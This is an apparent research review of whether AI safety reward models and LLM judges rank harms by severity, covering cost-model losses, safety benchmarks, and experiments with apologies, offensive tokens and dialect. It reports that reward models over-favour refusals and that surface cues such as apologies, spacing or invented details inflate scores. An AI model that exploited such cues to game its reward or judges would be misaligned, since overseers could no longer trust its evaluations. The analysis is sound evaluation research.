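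Language models wrote most of the 44,600 prompts. The researchers wrote guidelines and example prompts for each harm category, then asked a model for three prompts that ranged from minor to severe harm, so severity varies by design, at least between prompts. Small models based on Meta's Llama answered each prompt several times, and the researchers kept answers that were well written and differed from one another. Twenty-eight annotators then worked with an AI system to assign the labels, which Ji and colleagues say made the labels more consistent.

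The severity levels draw on American emergency management, Anthropic's policy for dangerous AI capabilities, and age ratings for films and video games. Emergency managers grade disasters by their consequences, but age ratings depend mostly on what the audience sees and hears, which is much closer to a surface cue.

Of the unsafe answers, 72.5% are moderate, 13.5% minor and 14% severe. Two unsafe answers picked at random would have the same severity level 56% of the time. Two answers to the same prompt probably match more often, because the prompt limits how much their harms can differ. Many pairs of unsafe answers therefore have no difference in severity level.

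Minor and severe harms also seem to be harder to recognize than moderate ones. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels, and it distinguished safe from unsafe with 93% accuracy. It identified 85% of the moderate cases but only 64% of the severe ones and 47% of the minor ones. The annotators might have applied the minor and severe labels inconsistently, or the classifier might have seen too few examples of them.

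The dataset also includes 166,800 preference judgements, some of which compare harmlessness separately from helpfulness. It is unclear how far these judgements reflect the severity levels. Ji and colleagues describe one set of comparisons as "based on the meta label", which could mean that annotators had to rank a severe answer below a moderate one, or only that they could see the labels. Severity could affect the judgements in either case, since annotators asked which answer is safer will presumably notice if one could kill somebody.

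### What the cost model does with the labels

The cost model, whose scores got worse along with human safety grades, belongs to a training method called Safe RLHF. The method uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, with higher costs for more harmful responses. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the method to systems that take images as well as text. They give the cost model's loss for a less harmful response y⁺ and a more harmful response y⁻ as

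L = −ln σ(C(x, y⁻) − C(x, y⁺)) − k [ln σ(s⁻ · C(x, y⁻)) + ln σ(s⁺ · C(x, y⁺))]

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, turned round because a high cost is bad. In the second, s is +1 for a response with a harmful label and −1 for one with a harmless label, and k sets how much the labels count. (The PKU-SafeRLHF paper prints only the label terms, although it describes them as an addition to the pairwise loss.)

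The label terms largely fix the constant that the pairwise term leaves free for each prompt. Suppose that, under a prompt about bombs, a refusal has a cost of −3 and the bomb instructions have a cost of 3. The two label terms then total about 0.10 (with k = 1). Adding five points to both costs leaves the pairwise term unchanged, but it puts the refusal on the harmful side of zero and raises the label loss to 2.13, so training would push the costs back down. The boundary between harmful and harmless should therefore sit near zero for every prompt, which ordinary pair training does not guarantee.

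This formula doesn't include the severity levels. A minor insult and a plan to poison a city both have s = +1, and if the model gives each a cost of 3, each adds about 0.05 to the loss. The label terms therefore don't train the model to give the plan a higher cost than the insult. If the cost model orders harmful responses by severity, the ordering must come from the comparisons or from what the underlying language model already represented.

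The harm comparisons seem difficult to learn from. In the image version, a cost model trained on 5,000 pairs picked the more harmful response only 54.5% of the time, while a helpfulness model trained on as many pairs picked the more helpful response 82.2% of the time. With 30,000 pairs, the cost model reached 80.4%. It was better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones, with 89.7% accuracy. The 80.4% presumably includes many easy pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, so accuracy on pairs of two harmful responses may well be lower.

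The size of a cost matters once policy training begins. Safe RLHF-V rewards the policy for helpfulness and penalizes it for cost, adjusting the penalty's weight using a running average of the costs. In an average, two refusals with costs of −3 cancel out one response with a cost of 6. If the insult and the poisoning plan both have a cost of 3, the policy receives the same penalty for each.

### The Safe RLHF-V rating scale

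For the image dataset, Ji and colleagues rated the safety of responses on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Harmful responses score from −1 to −3, with −3 the worst. A basic refusal that offers no guidance scores 0 or 1, and a refusal with warnings and explanations scores 2 or 3. They wanted to credit a model for explaining a danger as well as for declining to contribute to it.

This scale separates harm from refusal style better than most schemes do, and anyone studying severity can use only the negative half. But treating the whole scale as one quantity makes the difference between a curt refusal at 0 and a caring one at 3 as large as the difference between the curt refusal and the gravest harm. Preference pairs lose the distinction completely, because the label marks one response as safer whether it is a warmer refusal or a less deadly recipe.

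The models that wrote most of the responses were bad at declining concisely, so the researchers mixed in refusals from a single model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision-instruct, at a rate of 4%. A cost model could also learn to treat that model's writing style as a sign of safety.

The dataset also grades its images as safe, minor, moderate or severe, but the definitions of these levels rely on surface cues. A picture of a padlock or network symbol with no threatening intent counts as a minor cybersecurity threat, and a drink at a social gathering counts as minor alcohol and drug abuse. For terrorism, the levels rise from vague symbols to clearer references to an extremist group, and then to open propaganda or violence. The levels depend mostly on how explicitly a picture shows its theme, so a model could reproduce many of them correctly without estimating whether anyone would get hurt.

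## Benchmark tests on pairs of responses

Researchers usually test a trained reward model by giving it two responses to the same prompt and checking whether it scores the better one higher. The main safety benchmarks include both dangerous requests, where the better response is a refusal, and harmless requests that sound alarming, where the better response is an answer.

### How the benchmarks work

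*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, whose safety section has 740 pairs of responses. In 490 pairs, the prompt is dangerous, and the right response refuses while the wrong one is harmful text. In the other 250, the prompt is harmless, and the right response answers it while the wrong one refuses. All 250 harmless prompts and 154 of the dangerous ones come from XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues built to catch chatbots that refuse too much. A reward model's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the right response higher, so guessing gives 50%. The best open model at the time, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, got 92.2% on safety.

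Reward models often favour long, neatly formatted responses. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether they can still pick the right response when style varies. Its safety section has 284 dangerous prompts, such as how to make a bomb, and 157 harmless ones, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Each response comes in three versions (short, long, and long with formatting), and the benchmark compares every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average across all subjects, was right only 46.6% of the time when the wrong response had the more attractive style. Over all combinations of style, it scored 95.7% on safety, compared with 54.5% on code.

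Liu and colleagues suggest that reward models are more sensitive to harmful content than to errors in code or mathematics. That may be true, but the models could also be relying on wording, since a refusal differs from a bomb recipe in almost every word and keeps its refusal phrases when its length and formatting change. A reward model could also get the dangerous pairs right by recognizing GPT-4o's style, because GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful responses. Liu and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for this same flaw.

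*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has four responses per prompt instead of the original RewardBench's two, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Its safety section has 450 prompts, each with one response that declines and three that comply. A model is right only if it scores the refusal above the other three. Leading models scored about 20 points lower overall than on the original, but safety scores stayed high. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 got 96.9% on safety, and all the leading models that Malik and colleagues list got at least 88%. The best score for following precise instructions was 66.3%. General chat models acting as judges did slightly worse on safety than the best reward models, with 89.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

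Malik and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful reward models are in practice. Across 113 reward models, a model's average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses it picked in best-of-16 sampling. The check covered mathematics, coding, general knowledge and following instructions, so we can't infer much about harm from the correlation.

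### What a perfect score requires

These scores depend little on severity. The table illustrates this with the results that three hypothetical scorers would get if every pair counted equally and every response that complied with a dangerous request were harmful.

| Invented scorer | RewardBench safety | RM-Bench safety | RewardBench 2 safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always scores the refusal higher | 66% | 64% | 100% |
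| Grades severity perfectly and ignores helpfulness | 83% | 82% | 100% |
| Recognizes dangerous requests, but gives all harmful responses the same score | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect severity grader loses points on the harmless prompts. Explaining how to beat a video game enemy and refusing to explain it are both harmless, so both responses have a severity of zero. Tiny differences in score would then decide the result, and the grader would be right about half the time. The scorer that gets perfect results on every prompt treats an insult and a nerve gas recipe as equally bad.

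Neither kind of pair tests severity. The pairs with harmless prompts are useful for catching a general preference for refusals. In the pairs with dangerous prompts, as in the reservoir example, any scorer that ranks the refusal first is correct. A model that gets both kinds of pair right has therefore passed only the detection test.

An overall safety score can also hide which kind of pair a model gets wrong. Two of the twenty leading open models on RewardBench in 2024 scored 65.8% and 66.3% on safety, almost exactly what a model would get by always favouring the refusal. They may have made quite different mistakes.

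Accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight, however serious it is. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that, in training, some wrong rankings damage the policy while others have no effect or even help. The paper proposes versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by its effect on training. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. The paper uses "harm" to mean harm to the training process, but a benchmark could similarly weight mistakes by the severity of the harmful response.

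### Reward models trained on half the data

Tanwar and Atanasova tested the two kinds of prompt separately. They trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, including the harmlessness-only models described earlier. They started from six base models (three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2) and trained each on only the harmlessness part, only the helpfulness part, or both, using three random seeds for each combination. The table shows average accuracy. Random guessing would give 50% in every row except the last, where it would give 25%.

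| Test | Right response | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, dangerous | Refusal | 98.67% | 11.51% | 86.08% |
| XSTest, harmless | Answer | 5.76% | 91.36% | 63.91% |
| RM-Bench, dangerous | Refusal | 97.39% | 8.31% | 83.96% |
| RM-Bench, harmless | Answer | 11.56% | 91.72% | 57.84% |
| RewardBench, offensive requests | Refusal | 99.00% | 18.67% | 87.00% |
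| RewardBench, dangerous requests | Refusal | 95.78% | 0.22% | 41.56% |
| RewardBench, Do Not Answer | Refusal | 88.73% | 11.15% | 31.17% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | Refusal | 69.68% | 11.09% | 33.41% |

The harmlessness-only models barely distinguished between dangerous and harmless prompts. A model that graded only harm would score near 50% on the harmless XSTest prompts, so their score of 5.76% is strong evidence that they responded to something other than harm. The results don't show what it was, but the models might have rewarded refusal phrases or penalized answers containing words like "kill".

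Larger models didn't do better. On the harmless XSTest prompts, the largest GPT-2 model scored 3.2% and the smallest 6.7%. The largest SmolLM2 model scored 4.4% and the smallest 8.3%. This makes sense if the problem lies in the data. The harmlessness part contains few pairs in which a helpful answer beats a refusal, so even a more capable model has few examples from which to learn when answering is better.

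The harmlessness-only models could usually favour refusals and still get about 70% on RewardBench 2, as the last row shows, although a model that always favoured refusals would get 100%. The refusal has to beat three responses at once. If it won each comparison 89% of the time and the results were independent, it would beat all three about 70% of the time. That is also close to these models' accuracy on the pairs from Do Not Answer, a set of questions that chatbots should refuse.

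The helpfulness-only models did the opposite, scoring the answer higher for nearly every prompt. Tanwar and Atanasova emphasize that the mixed models often did worse than the specialists, and they trace part of the conflict between the two objectives to neurons that both use. The comparison is fair on any single row, but a specialist could score high on one row just by favoring the same kind of response for nearly every prompt. Averaged over the two XSTest rows, the harmlessness-only models got 52%, the helpfulness-only models 51%, and the mixed models 75%. Only the mixed models could tell dangerous requests from harmless ones to any useful degree, and here size did seem to help. The average rose from 68% for the smallest SmolLM2 model to 83% for the largest.

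The same problem affects a measure that Tanwar and Atanasova call behavioural retention. They took the safety pairs that at least one specialist got right and found that the mixed models got about 62% of them right. Since one specialist nearly always picks the refusal and the other nearly always picks the answer, at least one is right on almost every two-way pair. On those pairs, retention is therefore close to the mixed models' ordinary accuracy.

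The mixed models' results on offensive and dangerous requests are better evidence about severity. They scored the refusal above the harmful response for 87% of the offensive requests but only 42% of the dangerous ones, and all six base models showed a large gap in this direction. A model that graded severity would hardly be so much stricter about offensive text. The vocabulary of HH-RLHF may explain the gap, because slurs are a strong sign that a prompt comes from the harmlessness part, where refusals tend to win.

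Another possible explanation for the gap is that the harmful responses to dangerous requests looked more helpful. This probably accounts for some of it, since the helpfulness-only models picked the refusal for only 0.22% of the dangerous requests, compared with 18.67% of the offensive ones. But it does little to excuse the reward models, because clear and competent instructions for something dangerous are worse than muddled ones, and a reward model swayed by their quality is moving away from grading severity.

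### Narrower gaps and what the small models can't show

Mixed training also moved scores closer to zero, even when a mixed model made the same correct choice as a specialist. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as lower confidence. The Bradley–Terry formula would predict a similar effect in a model that relies on refusal phrases. Refusals usually win in one half of the data and often lose in the other, so the single score gap that best fits both halves is smaller.

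This change doesn't affect accuracy, and it wouldn't affect the result of DeepSeek-R1's training formula either if all the gaps shrank by the same factor. But anyone who used the gap between a refusal and a harmful response to measure severity would conclude that the harm had become milder, when the developers had only added helpfulness data.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the reward models that developers use. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and all six base models are tiny by current standards. All the training pairs came from one dataset with well-documented flaws, and a developer would be unlikely to train a general-purpose reward model on its harmlessness part alone. Larger models trained on better data can avoid a blanket preference for refusals. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.7% on RM-Bench's safety section. Even if all its mistakes were on the harmless prompts, it would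 still have judged about 88% of those correctly, compared with 12% for the harmlessness-only models.

### Accuracy depends on the topic

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which refusing a harmful request isn't always the right response. It contains 1,021 such requests, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, sorted into 12 topics. GPT-4 listed up to five features that a harmless response to each request should have, then scored responses by how many they had. The researchers used these scores to form about 7,000 pairs of responses.

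In one pair, a user wants to find an ex-partner's new address. The preferred response explains why this could be a problem and suggests legal channels, while the other is a curt refusal. A model that always favoured refusals would get this pair wrong. But the scores don't measure severity, because each feature counts equally. For a question about disguising a murder, GPT-4's list of features included both refusing to help and keeping a neutral tone, so a response could lose as much for its tone as for helping.

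Reward models did much worse on these pairs than on RewardBench's. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B fell from 92.2% to 66.3%, and Starling-RM-34B from 88.2% to 79.5%. Less reliable labels probably explain some of the drop. Human annotators agreed with 78% of the RMB harmlessness labels they checked, compared with 89% for RewardBench. But both models were scored against the same labels, and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B went from four points ahead of Starling-RM-34B to thirteen behind. A high score on pairs of one refusal and one harmful response evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about less obvious cases.

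Accuracy also varied a great deal by topic, as these four reward models show.

| Reward model | Specialized advice | Indiscriminate weapons | Privacy | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 88.1% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 75.1% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 89.3% | 85.0% | 72.2% | 48.3% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 85.3% | 75.3% | 74.1% | 51.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 74.4% | 79.5% | 74.1% | 72.6% |

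Of the eight reward models in the study that output a score directly, Eurus-RM-7b was the best on specialized advice (financial, medical or legal) and the third worst on sexual content. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was the worst on specialized advice and the third best on sexual content. Across all the models Zhou and colleagues tested, including LLM judges, rankings correlated weakly between specialized advice, privacy and the sexual topics, but strongly among the sexual topics. Rankings on most of the helpfulness tasks were also strongly correlated.

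If reward models differed mainly in how well they judged the severity of harm, the better ones should do well on most topics. The weak correlations suggest that each model has learned something more specific to the topic. The models may have learned keywords, or their developers may disagree about the rules, particularly for erotica, which some regard as harmful and others as ordinary fiction. A model with 48% accuracy on sexual content may be applying its own standards well, but those standards may differ from GPT-4's.

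Accuracy also didn't increase with the severity of the topic. Seven of the eight reward models were more accurate on specialized advice than on indiscriminate weapons, a topic that includes nerve gas and nuclear bombs. This is weak evidence, because the weapons pairs may just be harder to rank, and a model could rank a pair wrongly while still giving both responses very low scores. Because the benchmark only compares responses to the same prompt, it can't show whether the weapons responses scored lower than the bad financial advice.

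### Comparing harmful responses with each other

A direct test of whether a reward model ranks harms by severity would compare two harmful responses, one more severe than the other. No public benchmark seems to do this for reward models trained on preference pairs, although several include some of what such a test would need.

*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests whether metrics and judges of harmfulness rate four harmful responses to each prompt above the other responses. The scoring uses only the lowest rating among the four, so the order in which a judge ranks them doesn't affect its score. The benchmark does include a useful check on surface cues, because a judge gets full credit only if it also rates the harmful responses above ones that don't refuse but are irrelevant or useless, and so can't do much damage.

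Huo and colleagues also used responses graded by severity, but to test a model's internal vectors rather than its scores. The closest test is by Jiang and colleagues, who used pairs in which a model has to pick the less severe violation. However, their model was the only one in the comparison with explicit reward-model training, and two of the three test sets came from the same procedure as its training data, so the results provide little evidence about reward models in general.

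RewardBench 2 already contains much of the data needed for a severity test. Each of its 450 safety prompts has three responses that comply, and the scoring ignores how a model ranks those three. Another section offers a way to score the gaps between responses as well. It has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A severity test could likewise require the gap between an insult and a lethal recipe to be larger than the spread among equally mild insults. Someone would first have to grade the responses for severity, and many of the sets of three might contain harms of about equal severity.

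## Experiments that vary the wording

The two responses in a benchmark pair differ in wording as well as in harm, so several research groups have changed the wording while keeping the content the same. A reward model fails this invariance test if its score changes.

### Apologies in front of harmful text

Refusals often begin with an apology, so apologies are common in safe responses. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether LLM judges treat the apology itself as a sign of safety. Specialists in safety annotation wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child sexual abuse material. Various language models answered them, producing 2,303 pairs of responses. The researchers then added an apology for being a chatbot that could not answer to the start of a response and left the rest unchanged. In one example, the apology precedes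 a full set of tweets claiming that aircraft spray the public with unknown substances.

In the first test, 11 judges compared each response with an apologetic copy of itself and said which was safer or called a tie. The right answer was always a tie. The first column of figures shows the apologetic copy's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points. In the second, more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed when all its responses began with an apology.

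| Judge | Same response with and without apology | Responses from two models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The first test makes the bias look larger than it usually is in practice. When two texts are otherwise identical, even a tiny preference for apologies decides every comparison. Suppose a judge gave each response a score and an apology added a tenth of a point. The apologetic copy would always win, but the apology would not change the result between two responses a full point apart. The second test gives a better idea of the bias's size. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, apologies could turn an even contest between two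 models into roughly 65 to 35. Neither test shows whether an apology can outweigh a large difference in harm, because the researchers didn't grade the responses by severity.

Command R, the only judge that clearly penalized apologies, penalized an invented citation by almost the same margin (−48), so the penalty may not be specific to apologies. In the realistic test, the order of the two responses often affected a judge's choice more than an apology did, and it shifted Claude 3 Haiku's win rates by 29 points. Reward models avoid this order effect because they score each response separately.

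Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, in which several judges vote and the majority decides. The best jury, made up of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, was much less sensitive to wording than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it. The members' biases may explain this. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B had opposite order biases, which can cancel out, but both favoured apologies, and together they form a majority.

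The judges agreed with the human majority 62% to 71% of the time, but those that agreed more often were not reliably less sensitive to wording. Comparing the judges with human raters would therefore not have exposed this sensitivity.

All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published the same test on current models. The closest newer study, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), shares an author with the apology experiment. The researchers asked 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to label requests safe or unsafe. Adding an irrelevant note to a request barely affected accuracy. But when the researchers changed the definition of safety in the instructions, the judges mostly kept to the standards they had learned in training. Telling judges to disregard apologies might therefore do little, although the researchers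 didn't test this.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording a judge's prompt changed the share of responses the judge labeled harmful by up to 24.2 percentage points.

### Offensive words as one-word answers

The apology experiment tested only LLM judges. For reward models, the most detailed evidence on offensive vocabulary comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed list. The researchers took a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and had ten open reward models score every token on their lists as an answer. A model built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers, and one built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000.

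The smallest model, GRM-Gemma2-2B, gave these scores, among others:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "LOVE" | 4.562 |
| "pathologist" | −9.250 |
| "massacres" | −9.312 |
| A common profanity | −9.312 |
| "ransomware" | −9.375 |
| "murderers" | −9.500 |
| A homophobic slur | −9.500 |

The profanity scores the same as "massacres", "ransomware" scores below both, and "pathologist", a doctor who studies disease, scores barely higher. Exact ties can hide small differences, because scores this low move in steps of about 0.06, probably due to rounding, but a step is tiny compared with the 14-point range. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between "pathologist" and "massacres" implies that only 52% of people would prefer the answer with "pathologist".

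These scores aren't ratings of harm. The lowest-scoring words are all bad answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a one-word answer can't contain instructions for hurting anyone. A model that graded only how well an answer fits the question might produce much the same list.

Scores from another model by the same developer, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, support this reading. Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, such as ".assertFalse", which got −11.43, while "raping" got −10.68. A stray piece of code is useless as an answer but harms nobody. A low score from this model therefore seems to indicate a bad answer, whether or not it is harmful.

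Christian and colleagues tested ten reward models on lists of words that experts had rated by emotional tone; one list used a scale from −5 to 5. In eight of the models, scores rose more steeply with tone among positive words than among negative ones. These models therefore separated good from very good more sharply than bad from very bad, which would be a problem for proportionality if the same were true of harms.

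But when the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the slope was on average steeper among negative words, although only five of the ten models showed this clearly. Reward models can evidently distinguish between negative words when a negative word is a good answer. Christian and colleagues suspect that asking raters which response is better, as is usual, makes models less sensitive to differences among negative words. A reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs would be a good test of this, because the crowdworkers who labeled those pairs picked the worse reply.

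The researchers also compared the models with visitors to EloEverything, a website that shows people two entries from a list of more than 7,000, including sliced bread and the Holocaust, and asks which they rank higher. Agreement between people and models was weak among the 100 entries that people ranked highest (a rank correlation of 0.19) and almost absent among the 100 they ranked lowest (0.08). People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the visitors aren't a representative sample and "rank higher" is a vague instruction. Still, the weaker agreement among the lowest-ranked entries suggests that the models may not grade severity well.

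Words for groups of people got some of the strangest scores. Visitors to the website ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. In GRM-Llama3.2-3B, a plural noun for gay people scored −11.31, below "jihadists" at −11.06. Christian and colleagues think the preference data may be responsible, because identity terms often appear in unsafe or rejected examples. Chehbouni and colleagues found a similar imbalance for some groups when they audited HH-RLHF.

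Rankings of particular words aren't necessarily typical of reward models in general. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) extended the search to 54 prompts and found that rankings depended on which language model the reward model was built on. For positive questions, reward models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than those built on Llama did, while the Llama models favoured words about individual achievement and freedom. The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.

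### Explanations of hate speech

A reward model that follows vocabulary would penalize offensive language even when it has a legitimate purpose, for example when a moderator has to spell out the stereotype behind a post to explain why it is hateful. XSTest covers alarming words in harmless requests, while *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) covers them in responses.

The researchers started with about 31,000 social media posts. For the offensive ones, human annotators had already written the stereotype the post implied. Four language models then explained each post three times. The first explanation used only the post, the second also used the annotators' rating of how offensive it was, and the third added the targeted group and the stereotype. The researchers expected people to prefer the explanations with more information, and checked this on 200 examples.

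The table shows how often the explanation with more information won. The human figures are for offensive posts, and the other two columns are for general-purpose reward models also used in the token search.

| Comparison | People | ArmoRM | URM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating added vs post only | 48% | 62% | 58% |
| Stereotype added vs post only | 60% | 49% | 44% |
| Stereotype added vs rating only | 59% | 28% | 23% |

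Both reward models gave higher scores when the explanation drew on the offensiveness rating, then usually lowered them when it also drew on the stereotype. People slightly preferred explanations that included the stereotype. For offensive posts, they put all three explanations in the expected order only 21% of the time, compared with 17% for random ordering. These rankings don't justify treating the richest explanation as the correct choice in every case, but noise in them can't explain why the reward models rejected it about three times in four.

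Vecchi and colleagues blame an aversion to sensitive language. ArmoRM's scores correlated at up to 0.45 with a separate classifier's estimate of how inoffensive an explanation was, and URM's at up to 0.37. Scores also tended to fall as the sentiment became more negative. This fits a penalty for offensive words, but the explanations also differed in content, and the extra information could have made some of them clumsy. Replacing only the offensive words in a finished explanation would be a cleaner test.

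The same four language models also judged the explanations. They chose the stereotype-based explanation over the rating-based one only 11% of the time, but they also chose the rating-based one over the simplest only 19% of the time. They may have penalized extra information of any kind, or often given two explanations the same grade.

To fix this, the researchers trained a small add-on for ArmoRM, which scores qualities such as helpfulness and safety separately and then combines the scores into one number. The add-on changes how much each quality counts. With it, ArmoRM ranked the stereotype-based explanation above the rating-based one 79% of the time, up from 28% without it, so the separate scores evidently contained enough information to tell the two apart. But people preferred the stereotype-based explanation only 59% of the time. The add-on had learned the order the researchers expected,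 so it favoured these explanations more consistently than people did.

### The same content in another dialect

Dialect can also be used to test invariance, since translating a response into another dialect changes its wording but not its harm. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used rules of grammar and pronunciation to translate 1,843 RewardBench items into African American English, and tested 17 reward models on both versions. Accuracy was four percentage points lower on the translated versions on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

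Some of the new errors involved safety. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The model correctly scored the refusal higher in mainstream English, but in the African American English translation it preferred a response that supplied a PIN. Another model made the opposite mistake on a question about where to have a sick dog put down, favouring a sympathetic answer in mainstream English and a flat refusal in African American English.

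All 17 models also scored responses in mainstream English higher than their translations into African American English, even when the prompt was in African American English. The quality of the translations may partly explain this, because speakers of the dialect had rated the output of one of the two translation tools as only moderately natural (about 3 out of 5). On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated themselves, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test also has limitations, because the texts came mostly from social media and Mire and colleagues had to score them without a prompt.

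*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) provides evidence that reward models don't penalize individual dialect words. Elle repeated the token search with ten reward models, using tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and tokens found only in standard ones, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The dialect tokens scored 0.55 points higher on average, but they should have scored lower if the models penalized dialect words as such. This doesn't show that the models favor the dialect, since "regardless" is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

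Elle then gave the models whole reasoning problems in either Standard American English or African American English, each followed by the same answer. The differences were small and changed direction with the task. On average, answers to algorithm problems scored 0.43 points higher when the problem was in Standard American English, while answers to planning problems scored 0.14 points higher when it was in African American English. These are comparisons across prompts, and gaps that change direction between tasks are roughly what one would expect if the prompt constants were partly arbitrary.

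A word's score on its own is therefore a poor guide to its effect in a longer text. The profanity in the original token search scored very low as a one-word answer, but that doesn't establish how much a swear word would lower the score of an otherwise harmless reply.

### Estimating the weight of each feature

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, worked with full replies from HH-RLHF and estimated how much each of their features contributed to the score. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the replies for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, refusal, eloquence and positive sentiment. Then they fitted a regression:

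score = prompt constant + Σ (weight × feature) + error

Each feature is 1 if the reply has it and 0 otherwise. The weight estimates how many points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same. The prompt constant accounts for whatever the two replies in a pair share, so the weights reflect differences between replies to the same prompt.

The researchers applied this regression to versions of a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, from before and after training on HH-RLHF. The weight for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the weight for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. After training, a harmless reply scored about two points higher than a harmful one with the same other labels, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. This is evidence against the simplest surface-cue account, because the regression held refusal and sentiment constant.

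The harmlessness label is yes-or-no, so its weight of 2.09 averages over insults and serious crimes and can't show whether graver harms lost more points. The labels may also reflect the cues that the regression was supposed to separate out. Of the judges in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment, an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo was the most affected by apologies. If the labelling model was also more likely to label polite wording harmless, the harmlessness weight would include part of the effect of politeness.

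To test wording more directly, Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs, changing the tone but keeping the meaning. They concentrated on replies whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The trained reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of the original pairs and 71% of the rewritten ones. Of the features they tested, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the model would switch from a correct ranking to a wrong one rose by a factor of 1.13 when the preferred reply became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected reply became more positive. (The paper's text attributes the second figure to the preferred reply, but its notation marks the rejected one.) These effects are small, since a factor of 1.13 would raise a 5% chance of a new error to about 5.6%.

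A list of features chosen in advance can miss cues that affect a reward model's scores. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had a language model propose features based on responses and their scores. Other language models then rewrote responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The average score gap between the two versions measures the feature's effect on the score. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the reward model's score but made Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, less likely to prefer the response.

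The method was applied to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. In one batch of questions about politics, putting three spaces between words raised the average score by 0.41. For questions about events that never happened, adding invented details raised it by 2.52. A gap that size corresponds to a 93% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula, but the judge preferred the version with the invented details only 16% of the time.

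The two biases show that a reward model can lead a major benchmark and still respond strongly to features that make an answer worse, though neither bias involves offensive language or refusals. Because the method measures score gaps, it could also compare how much a swear word lowers the score with how much a more severe harm does.

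## Probes and features inside reward models

A reward model calculates its score from an internal vector, which may contain information about severity that does not affect the score. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as how harmful a response is, from the vector alone. The reward model stays frozen during training, so the probe can use only what the vector already contains.

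### What a probe can show

The reward model scores a response by computing h · w, where h is the response's vector and w is the model's weights. A linear probe for severity computes h · v, where v is learned separately and need not resemble w.

In an invented example, each response is a vector of two numbers, the first for severity and the second for refusal phrases. A working poison recipe is (3, 0), a mild insult is (1, 0) and a refusal is (0, 1). A probe with v = (1, 0) grades their severity correctly as 3, 1 and 0. A reward model with w = (0, 2) scores them 0, 0 and 2, so the recipe and the insult get the same score.

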